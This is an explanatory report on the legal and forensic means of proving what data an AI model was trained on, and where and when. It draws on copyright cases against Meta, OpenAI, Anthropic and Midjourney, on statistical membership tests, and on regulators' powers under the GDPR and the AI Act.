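# How to establish what data an AI model was trained on, where and when

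## What has to be proved, and what traces training leaves

A developer trains an AI model by running a program that adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the model predicts a large body of data, such as text, images or video, well. The weights determine how the model behaves, but they contain no list of the works used to set them. Courts, privacy regulators and auditors increasingly have to find out after the fact what data a model was trained on, where and when. They can examine the developer's records, records held by other companies, and the model itself.

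In July 2025 two makers of adult films, Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama language models. They allege that Meta took their films to train AI models, using BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol whose users upload pieces of a file to one another while downloading it. Judge Eumi K. Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the allegations in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The producers allege that someone used 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta to torrent the films 157 times between 2018 and 2025. Including other addresses that they attribute to Meta, they allege at least 6,008 downloads and 2,396 films. The suit has since grown to 2,973 films and could cost Meta up to $446 million, according to TorrentFreak journalist Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific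 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*.

An accusation of this kind breaks down into claims that need separate proof:

1. Acquisition: the developer obtained the data.
2. Retention: it kept a copy.
3. Training: it trained a model on the data.
4. Version: it trained the particular model in dispute on the data.
5. Place: it did so in a particular country.
6. Date: it did so before or after a particular day.

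To show acquisition, the producers rely on internet addresses. Under an appeals court precedent, *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, a plaintiff must show more than that the defendant subscribes to the connection, because many people may use it. Judge Lee found the additional support in the pattern of downloads. On 15 December 2022, addresses that the producers attribute to Meta torrented a run of files with "teen" in the name, from pornography to *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, and one of Meta's own addresses downloaded another such file the same day. On another occasion, several addresses downloaded eight episodes of the comedy *Ted Lasso* out of order. People choosing something to watch rarely download files this way, so the judge inferred that an algorithm was working through key terms. At this stage a US court generally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the inference only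 had to be plausible, and none of it has been proved yet.

Meta's lawyers argued in *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2025) that 157 films in seven years, or about 22 a year, suggested that employees, contractors or visitors were downloading for themselves. By October 2026 the company had given the producers' lawyers the names of five employees who appear to have viewed or opened the films, according to Van der Sar in *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows*. Meta says that these employees' activity had nothing to do with AI training and that it has found no evidence that they torrented anything. It also says that most of the 47 corporate addresses belonged to a public internet service that it phased out in 2019. That may explain early downloads, but the judge relied partly on activity from corporate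 addresses in December 2022 and May 2023.

BitTorrent uploads are evidence of retention because nobody can upload a file without still having it. The producers say that the addresses went on uploading 1,335 films for at least three days after the full copy had arrived. This shows that someone kept the films for days, but not that a copy ever reached a training dataset. The complaint gives little detail about training or model versions. It names Meta's Movie Gen video models, Llama and "various other" models without linking any film to any of them.

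Meta also disputed the dates, arguing that downloads starting in 2018 could hardly have served generative video research that, by the producers' own account, began in 2022. Yet the same motion mentions SlowFast, a Meta system for recognising actions in video, which came out in 2019, so the gap between the downloads and the research depends on which model is considered. Meta also cited testimony from another case to show that its torrenting began only in 2024. Judge Lee read the testimony more narrowly, as covering one employee's work on one pirate library. On that reading, it does not show when other download operations began.

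Location has mattered little so far. An IP address can help show where a file was downloaded, but the data centre later used to train on it may be in another country.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of methods for tracing images and video: "each method should be judged by the claim it can support."

### Which claims matter in which area of law

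Meta asked the court to dismiss the case because the producers had not shown which models trained on their films, but Judge Lee refused. The producers claim that downloading and uploading the films infringed copyright, whether or not any model trained on them. Plaintiffs in two other California cases, against Google and against the makers of the DBRX models, complained of copying during training, so those courts required them to allege that their works were in the training data. How much an investigator has to find therefore depends on the legal theory.

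Courts can also treat claims within a single case separately. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over pirated books, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the training was fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that this left the BitTorrent distribution claims as the last unresolved part of the case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge treated training on books separately from keeping a library of pirated ones. Where the training happened can be just as decisive, because copyright is national. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI in England for lack of evidence that the training happened there.

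Developers often respond to complaints by changing a model's output, for example with a filter that blocks certain answers or with machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to try to remove the influence of particular data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither can undo an infringement that has already happened. Even if the model answered exactly as if it had been retrained without the disputed works, they say, a developer that saved an unlicensed collection of books to its server infringed when it saved them. Deleting the books later would not change that, though it may reduce what the developer owes.

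This reasoning is strong for downloads but weaker for training, because Utsunomiya and colleagues start from the premise that unauthorised training infringes copyright, and Judge Chhabria ruled the other way. They also argue that the weights remain a copy of the work because someone with the right tools could still extract it. That is a fair point about an unchanged model behind a filter, but it is harder to reconcile with perfect unlearning, which they assume leaves nothing in the outputs that could have come from the work. For an investigator, the absence of a work from a model's answers today is poor evidence about whether the developer downloaded that work three years ago.

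Under data protection law, what a model can reveal now is part of the legal question, whereas it has no bearing on whether a download infringed copyright. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, stated in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it and the chance of obtaining that data through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB (2025) added in webinar slides that "the bar is high". If a developer has truly anonymised a model before deployment, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to that model, and earlier unlawful processing should not affect its later operation.

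Regulators can still act on the original breach. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) lists their remedies, from fines to erasing part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. An order to erase part of a dataset can only be carried out if somebody can identify that part. Regulators may also need to establish that a company did not train on certain data. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, the Irish Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had planned to train on data from users' private messages and had now committed not to. It promised to make sure that they keep to this. To do so, it will have to check that no relevant training run used such messages, which is a much larger task than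 finding one message in one run.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Whether a company broke these export controls can depend on which chips it used, where those chips were, who controlled them and which rules applied at the time, while the content of the training data may be irrelevant.

### How training works and what it leaves behind

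Developers first collect data by copying web pages in bulk, buying or licensing datasets, drawing on their own users' data, and generating new examples with other models. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues, for criminal investigators, the traces that this and later steps may leave. A download leaves entries in the access log of the server that supplied the file, and a purchase leaves records of negotiations and payments. The raw files often contain details of their origin that aren't used in training but that an investigator needs. Staeves and colleagues drew the catalogue from published literature and stopped once at least three further publications added nothing, so it lists traces that might exist but can't show which ones a given company keeps.

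Next, the developer cleans the data. Programs remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, and workers or other models may label what remains. A file may be removed at this stage, which is one reason that proving a developer acquired it does not prove a model was trained on it. The code for each cleaning step and any partly cleaned copies show what was kept. A careful developer also keeps a manifest, which lists the files with their sizes, sources and dates. It usually includes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If someone has deleted all this, the operating system may still have a record of which programs ran and which files changed.

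The developer then uses a program called a tokeniser to split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replace each with a number. "Retraining" might become "re", "train" and "ing". Anyone with the matching tokeniser can turn the resulting files back into readable text and search it.

During training, the program takes the tokens in batches. The model predicts each next token in a batch, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A random number generator typically sets the order of the batches from a recorded starting number called a seed, so the same seed, code and settings can reproduce that order. A file's presence in the training folder does not prove that the model was trained on it, because a run may go through some sources several times and stop before it reaches all of another. The seed, the settings and the log of the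 model's prediction error at each step can narrow down what the program read and when.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. An examiner can compare successive checkpoints to see how the model changed between them. Many developers rent their hardware from a compute provider, the company or unit whose data centre runs the training. The provider then has its own contracts, invoices and usage logs.

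Developers train most large language models in several phases. Pretraining covers the bulk of the data, often trillions of tokens, and gives the model its general command of language. Mid-training continues with a smaller and more selective mixture, for instance of mathematics, code or long documents. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, using sample answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for solving problems. The phases use different datasets, which different teams may manage, so a demand for "the pretraining data" can miss the disputed material. The phase also matters when proving which versions of a model were trained on that material. Developers often build several releases from one pretrained model. If the pretraining data included a book, every release derives from a model trained on it, but if the book was added only in one release's post-training,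 the others may not have been trained on it.

| Trace | Usual holder | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Download and access logs | Data source, internet provider, developer | Acquisition, date |
| Licences, negotiations, payments | Seller, bank, developer | Acquisition, date |
| Raw and cleaned files, manifests | Developer, storage provider | Acquisition, retention |
| Tokenised files, seeds, settings, training logs | Developer | Training, version, date |
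| Checkpoints | Developer, sometimes in a compute provider's storage | Training, version, date |
| Usage logs and invoices for hardware | Compute provider | Place, date |
| Final weights | Developer, or anyone if it publishes them | Training, version |

Staeves and colleagues recommend searching for traces of every stage, whichever stage the suspected offence occurred in. Backups and old audit reports can show what state a system was in on a given day, long after the developer has changed it.

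### Three kinds of developer

The value of a trace as evidence depends on who controlled it. A cooperative developer keeps good records, hands them all over and helps the examiner read them. Its records can still contain mistakes, but not deliberate ones. A careless developer does not intend to mislead, but it has lost files, reused folder names or never recorded which dataset went into which run. The resulting gaps may hurt or help its case. A concealing developer decides what the examiner sees, and may delete or alter the rest. Its records deserve weight only as far as someone can check them against evidence outside its control.

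Outsiders often can't easily tell carelessness from concealment. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. In September 2026 the judge told Meta's counsel that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports. Either a poor search or a decision to withhold material would produce such a list.

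People can also suspect concealment without enough evidence. Strike 3 first warned Meta's lawyers by email on 20 March 2025. Within hours it recorded torrenting from the home connection of a man it identifies as a Meta executive, and it suggested that Meta had moved the activity there to avoid detection. According to Van der Sar's article on the executive, Meta replied that, by the producers' own account, the hidden downloads began in 2018 and those on corporate addresses continued long after the warning. The timing is consistent with either a cover-up or a man downloading films at home for his own use.

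### Reading the result of a statistical test

When records are missing or suspect, an examiner can test the model itself. Many such tests start from the log-likelihood of a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The probability of the phrase is their product, 0.01. For long texts the product becomes extremely small, so statisticians add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives a log-likelihood of about −4.6. Training on a text tends to raise this score, bringing it closer to zero. But a proverb or a standard contract clause scores high anyway, because the model was trained on many other texts that contain it, so a score is informative only when compared with others.

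Suppose an examiner has 1,000 texts that the developer certainly used and a held-out set of 1,000 similar texts that it certainly did not. The examiner scores each text and flags those above a cut-off. The counts below are invented.

| Cut-off | Used texts flagged | Unused texts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 100 |
| Middle | 400 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 20 |
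| Lenient | 800 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 2.7 |

At the middle cut-off, the true-positive rate (the share of used texts that the examiner flags) is 40%, and the false-positive rate (the share of unused texts that the examiner flags) is 2%. A lower cut-off raises both. Researchers often sum up all the cut-offs in one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; these counts give about 0.8. The AUC can be misleading in a legal setting, where false accusations do serious harm and strict cut-offs matter most, because two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly at those cut-offs.

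The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the developer did not use the text. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if that assumption is true. For a text exactly at the middle cut-off, the p-value is 0.02, because 20 of the 1,000 unused texts scored as high or higher. This does not mean there is a 2% chance that the developer did not use the text. A low p-value is also weaker evidence when someone runs many tests, because a claimant who checks 1,000 unused works at this cut-off should expect about 20 false hits.

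The likelihood ratio is more useful to a court. It is how many times more probable a finding is if the developer used the text than if it did not. For a flag at the middle cut-off, the ratio is 40% divided by 2%, or 20. The probability that the developer used a flagged text also depends on how probable that was before the flag. If other evidence makes use and non-use equally likely, a flag raises the probability of use to about 95%. If only one in a hundred such texts went into training, the same flag raises it to only about 17%. A ratio based on small counts may also be unreliable. The ratio of 100 in the strict row depends on a single flagged unused text, and would fall to 33 if chance had produced three.

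### Standards of proof

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts generally decline to express as a percentage. In the invented example, the flag that raises the probability from even odds to 95% would comfortably meet the civil standard, if the assumptions behind it hold, while the one that reaches 17% would fail it. Combining likelihood ratios across a whole case is harder, because the pieces of evidence may depend on one another.

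Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the standard of proof. The film producers must eventually prove that Meta downloaded their films. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators assessing a claim that a model is anonymous should review the documentation the developer provides to demonstrate anonymity. Missing records may therefore help a developer in a copyright suit but hurt it before a privacy regulator.

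## Powers to preserve and demand training records

The developer holds most of the traces that training leaves, so an investigator first has to get access to them. A claimant in a US court does this through discovery, the pretrial procedure in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A regulator uses statutory powers. Both usually first stop the developer from deleting records, then request them, inspect what it offers, and turn to a judge or a fine if it refuses.

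### Preservation

A company in the United States must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Claimants often send a letter listing what they want kept, but a letter may not be enough. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in December 2023. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), it learned only in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs, which record its answers. By then, the newspapers suing OpenAI had sent a preservation letter and made several explicit requests.

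The dispute reached the court in January 2025, according to the Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In that order, dated 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users chose to delete. The order applied only from that date, so it could not recover anything deleted in the nearly 17 months since the lawsuit began. In October the two sides agreed to end the general obligation as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI kept the logs it had already saved and, from then on, had to preserve only those associated with web domains that the newspapers named.

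### Requests

Claimants can request documents, send written questions (interrogatories), and question witnesses under oath (depositions). Under the federal rules, the information they seek must be relevant and proportional, meaning its likely value justifies the burden of producing it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court used proportionality to decide which post-training data Meta had to produce. It ordered Meta to produce the datasets that dealt with intellectual property. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, also asked for the raw data from which Meta had selected examples for fine-tuning, a part of post-training. The court refused, citing a passage in Meta's Llama 2 paper that called the raw data "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Cen and colleagues object that Meta wrote the passage to explain how it had selected its data, and that the court turned it into a finding about the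 burden of disclosure. They have a point, but Meta had left most of the raw data out of fine-tuning, so disclosure could have revealed little about what the model was trained on. It could have revealed more about what Meta had acquired.

A request for training records should name the filters applied to the data, since these determine which of the collected files reach the model. Opponents of Midjourney, which makes an image generator, asked it to describe in detail how it trains its models. The two sides then argued over whether the question covered Midjourney's data filters, as a filing in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025) shows.

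Developers can also request training records from the companies suing them. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over images of their characters. A judge ordered the studios to disclose any consumer-facing generative AI that they had trained, or considered training, on the disputed works, including datasets, data sources or model weights. The studios did not have to do the same for internal tools, which would provide little evidence of industry custom, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026).

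The main weakness of a request is that the developer carries out the search. In *Kadrey*, a Meta representative testified that the company could not find details of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Logs documenting the download surfaced in April 2025. A link in a document Meta had produced later led the plaintiffs to two internal dataset catalogues that Meta had never searched. According to their motion, Meta also did not search a cloud storage folder until September 2025, and the folder held evidence of torrenting that Meta had denied. The court granted further discovery on all three matters. Either careless searching or concealment could explain each of them.

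### Inspection

Developers often offer to let claimants look at the data instead of handing it over. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' side had to view the datasets at Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025). OpenAI let the newspapers suing it search its training data on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's own systems.

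The newspapers had kept their search results on a machine that OpenAI administered. In November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, the folder structure and file names on that machine disappeared. The newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their work, and that the recovered files could no longer reliably show where their articles appeared in the data. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI replies that the Times had requested the settings change that caused the loss, was wrongly storing its results on a temporary drive, and only needed to run the searches again.

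The newspapers then tried to shift the work to OpenAI by asking it to admit or deny facts about individual articles. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million such requests. The two sides eventually agreed on searching the training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Exact matching can miss an article that another website paraphrased. A six-word match may also come from a third party's quotation, so someone still has to check each match.

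Developers also object that inspection exposes trade secrets. Meta said it withheld the mix of data used to train Llama 2 "for competitive reasons", and the choice of data does affect a model's quality. Courts usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. These limits matter especially when the claimant may be building its own AI, as the questions put to the film studios suggest.

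### The Midjourney order

On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a more demanding procedure that the two sides in the studios' case had negotiated. Under Rule 33(d) of the federal rules, a party may answer a written question by handing over records that contain the answer, and Midjourney had chosen to do this in November 2025. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarizes the steps.

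Midjourney must first identify every storage location that holds image or video data used to train its video model or versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and confirm in writing that these locations hold all of the data. This guards against the problem in *Kadrey*, where nobody had searched some of the relevant storage. But the studios have to trust that Midjourney knows where its data is and has listed every location. They could check the list against the storage provider's bills and account records, which Midjourney did not write.

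Midjourney must then transfer a complete copy of the data to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and that it cannot access. The copy includes captions, metadata and any embedding vectors (lists of numbers computed to represent the content of an image or text) that Midjourney has retained. The experts can search the copy as they like without losing their results or revealing their searches. Midjourney cannot alter the data after the transfer, but the copy shows only what was in storage in 2026, so it will lack any files removed since Version 4 came out in 2022.

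Midjourney must also supply a manifest, so the experts can check whether every listed file arrived. If the manifest includes hashes, they can also check that the files did not change in transit. A manifest written for a lawsuit cannot show that it matches what Midjourney used years earlier. Showing that would require an older list or a pre-commitment, which is a hash lodged before training.

Finally, a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios may question that person under oath. They can ask who ran the search, which accounts it covered and how the company decided that a dataset belonged to a given version. Even so, an honest witness can be wrong, as the testimony about Meta's downloads showed.

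These steps work well against a careless developer because they force it to make an inventory and put someone in charge of it. They are weaker against a developer that destroyed files before the order, since every later step starts from what remains. Even a complete set of files does not prove that the model was trained on every file. The studios may have to establish that from other records, because Midjourney will have met its duty to produce the datasets once it complies. The two sides share the costs of transfer and storage, which partly answers the usual objection about expense.

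### User privacy and the ChatGPT logs

Privacy is a harder problem than cost because the people whose conversations are being sought are not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025. The news organizations later asked for 120 million, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). They accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it had kept. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

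Judge Wang rejected this proposal in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The judges accepted that conversations without newspaper text were relevant to fair use, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the newspapers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Judge Wang considered three safeguards sufficient, namely the reduction to 20 million chat logs, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Judge Stein found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. This test is deferential, so another judge could weigh the same considerations differently.

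Judge Stein also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the targets of a wiretap. The distinction is sound, but people who confide in a chatbot do not expect a newspaper's experts to read the conversation. Removing names may not protect them. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that researchers can often link supposedly anonymous data back to individuals, and a long conversation may contain many clues to the user's identity. On the other side, the lecturer Ryan Kriger argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

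OpenAI has complied. It says it masked private information and set up access controls to keep the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. The date matters because a filter can hide what a model can reproduce. Even so, logs are only indirect evidence of training. An article that appears word for word in a log suggests that the model trained on a copy of it, unless the model fetched the text from the web during the conversation. Finding no such article proves little, because most users never ask for one.

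### Evidence from other companies

A claimant can also send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to a company outside the lawsuit. In August 2026 the plaintiffs in three cases against Meta subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta argues that uploading pirated books was an unavoidable part of downloading them through BitTorrent, so the plaintiffs asked whether the two companies had downloaded similar collections with uploading switched off. They also asked about the companies' attempts to license books and how well their models write literary text.

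Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused all three requests on 10 September, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). He found that the plaintiffs had not proven a link between other companies' models and Meta's defence, and that the licensing evidence was irrelevant under an earlier ruling in *Kadrey*. He also reasoned that the plaintiffs' own expert could test what BitTorrent software can do. According to the order, Anthropic said it trained only early research models, and no publicly available Claude model, on text from the pirate libraries at issue in *Bartz*. OpenAI said its own use of such libraries was very limited and years old. The denial meant the plaintiffs could not use the subpoenas to test either statement.

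A day later, the same judge ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting, including rented ones, Van der Sar reports. These files record the commands operators typed, so they may show how Meta set up its software. Meta had argued that the logs it had already produced were enough.

The refused subpoenas concerned how other developers had behaved. The judge's reasoning is less of an obstacle to subpoenaing a company that holds records about the defendant itself, such as a dataset seller or compute provider. Even then, the defendant and that company may each refer the request to the other. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software for screening job applicants, Workday said that applicants' data belonged to its customers. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed the customers, the customers referred them back to Workday, whose servers held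 the data.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues argue that claimants against AI companies often have to show why they need access to a system before they can get it, but the facts that would show this are inside the system. The developer can reply that a general description is enough, or that the material is secret, private or too expensive to produce. The researchers call the result the "privatization of proof".

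Their clearest numbers come from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the courts refused access in 21. The refusal rate hardly depended on which test a court used for admitting scientific evidence. In one refusal, a California appeals court considered published descriptions of the method, expert testimony and validation studies sufficient. But the program's developer had written most of the studies that courts relied on. In the three cases where defendants won access, they could point to comparable programs in which independent reviewers had found errors. In one of the three, *State v. Pickett*, the defendant could do so only because a court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of the source code for FST, a DNA program based on the same method.

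These figures do not show how likely a court is to order access to training data, because the TrueAllele defendants wanted code from a company that was usually not a party to the case, while copyright claimants sue the developer directly. Copyright claimants can also often start from public evidence, such as a model's image of Darth Vader or its copy of a news article. The orders against OpenAI and Midjourney show that courts will grant extensive access in such cases. The catch-22 is more serious for a photographer or small publisher whose work never appears recognisably in a model's output.

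To help judges decide, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test:

1. Does the claimant need the access? The court compares what each side has, including data, documents, computing power and expertise. It stops if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. Is the request proportionate? The court divides the benefit of the requested access to the claimant by the risk to the developer. It then does the same for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
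3. Is there a safer alternative? The developer may offer another kind of access, such as a supervised search, provided that it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and does not lower the ratio.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a publisher has a few copied articles and wants to prove that the model was trained on its work. The baseline is permission to query the model, which is worth $2 million to the publisher and carries a $100,000 risk for the developer, a ratio of 20. Searching the training data is worth $30 million and carries a $1 million risk, so it passes because its ratio of 30 is above the baseline. A full copy is worth $40 million but carries a $10 million risk, so it fails with a ratio of 4. Cen and colleagues expect a search to have a fair chance and a demand for the full pretraining data to fail. Midjourney's agreement therefore gives the studios more than this test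 normally would.

The test requires judges to compare specific kinds of access, so a developer cannot settle the matter just by claiming a trade secret. But the benefit and risk of access are hard to measure. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access, which may have little to do with its value as evidence. A huge dataset would be very expensive to recreate even if one page of it would settle the case. The developer is the main source of information about its own risk and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

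### What regulators can demand

Regulators can ask for records without first winning a discovery dispute. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Office can also obtain access to these models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it kept the August 2026 date for these powers.

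Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office's powers escalate, beginning with document requests under Article 91. The documents that developers must keep cover where their training data came from and how they selected it. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, which mentions access to source code but not to training datasets. An investigation into data will therefore depend heavily on the documents. The office can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it must first discover the fault. It must protect trade secrets, so a copyright owner cannot count on seeing what the office obtains.

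Since 2018, Article 58 of the GDPR has given data protection authorities broader powers to audit a company, order it to provide any information they need, and enter its premises to inspect equipment. They can also act before an investigation is complete. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from EU users that summer. The powers are less effective against a company with no presence in Europe. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it used for training, among other things, and found its answer completely insufficient. DeepSeek maintained that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but such an order does not give investigators access to training records on foreign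 servers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a demand that covered the sources of its training data and how it had obtained them. The FTC has also required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to destroy facial recognition models developed with its users' photos and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. The FTC had to rely on the company to identify those models, as with Midjourney's declaration.

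### Public disclosure laws

Some laws require developers to publish information about their training data before anyone opens an investigation. The AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the internet domains from which they scraped the most content, generally the top 10%. They do not have to list individual works, so a novelist whose book came from a pirate library may learn nothing from the summary, though a newspaper may find its domain listed.

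Many summaries also appear to be missing. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one. The estimate of 20 is preliminary and excludes older models, whose developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries.

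California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The summary must also give the period when the data was collected and the dates when the developer first used the datasets. Those dates could help a claimant find contradictions with records that emerge later. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices.

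## Reading the developer's own records

An examiner who obtains records through a court order has to work out what each one proves, whether the order produces one spreadsheet or a storage system full of files. Engineers keep most of these records to compare experiments and restart crashed jobs, seldom with a court in mind. The records are therefore fairly reliable about matters nobody was disputing at the time, but they often leave out details an engineer had no reason to note, such as which copy of a book a program used.

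### What each record can prove

A large training project normally produces most of the following records.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download and torrent logs | A machine fetched certain files on a certain date | Whether anyone used them |
| Storage listings | Files with certain names, sizes and dates were in a folder | What the folder held before and after |
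| Data catalogues | The company knew it had a dataset and where it came from | Whether the entry matches the files |
| Filtering code | Which files the program would keep or reject | Which version of the code ran, and on what |
| Mixture settings | What share of training the developer planned for each source | Whether the run followed the plan to the end |
| Data-loader state | How far a run had read into each source at a given step | What text lay there, if the tokenised files are gone |
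| Job-scheduler logs | Which program ran on which machines, when, and under whose account | What data it read, unless the command names it |
| Experiment logs | The run's settings and its prediction error at each step | What was inside a dataset that the log only names |
| Checkpoint metadata | Which run and step produced a set of weights | Which product later used those weights |
| Messages | What people knew, planned and argued about | Whether they carried out the plan |
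| Purchase records | The company paid for a copy | Whether it trained on that copy or another one |

The data loader, the program that reads the tokenised files and assembles the batches, often saves its position with each checkpoint so that a crashed run can resume at the right place. This saved state is the closest thing to direct evidence of what a model was trained on, but a developer may lose it by deleting old checkpoints to free up space.

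Staeves and colleagues assessed how ready forensic methods are for such records. They judged established techniques good enough to find out where data came from and how a company obtained it. In their view, investigators need adapted methods to trace what happened to the data during cleaning, partly because there is too much text to read by hand, and new methods to show how the data affected the model. They also point out that some data preparation can happen during training, in which case the files on disk differ from what the model read.

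### Following one book from download to batch

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, traces how Anthropic acquired books. One of them was *The Lost Night*, a novel by the first-named plaintiff, Andrea Bartz. In early 2021 an Anthropic cofounder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million files from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. All three collections included *The Lost Night*. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of print books, including the novel.

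The copies were easy to find because most file names in Books3 identified the book, and LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs. An examiner who finds both a catalogue entry and the file it describes has good evidence that the developer acquired and kept a copy.

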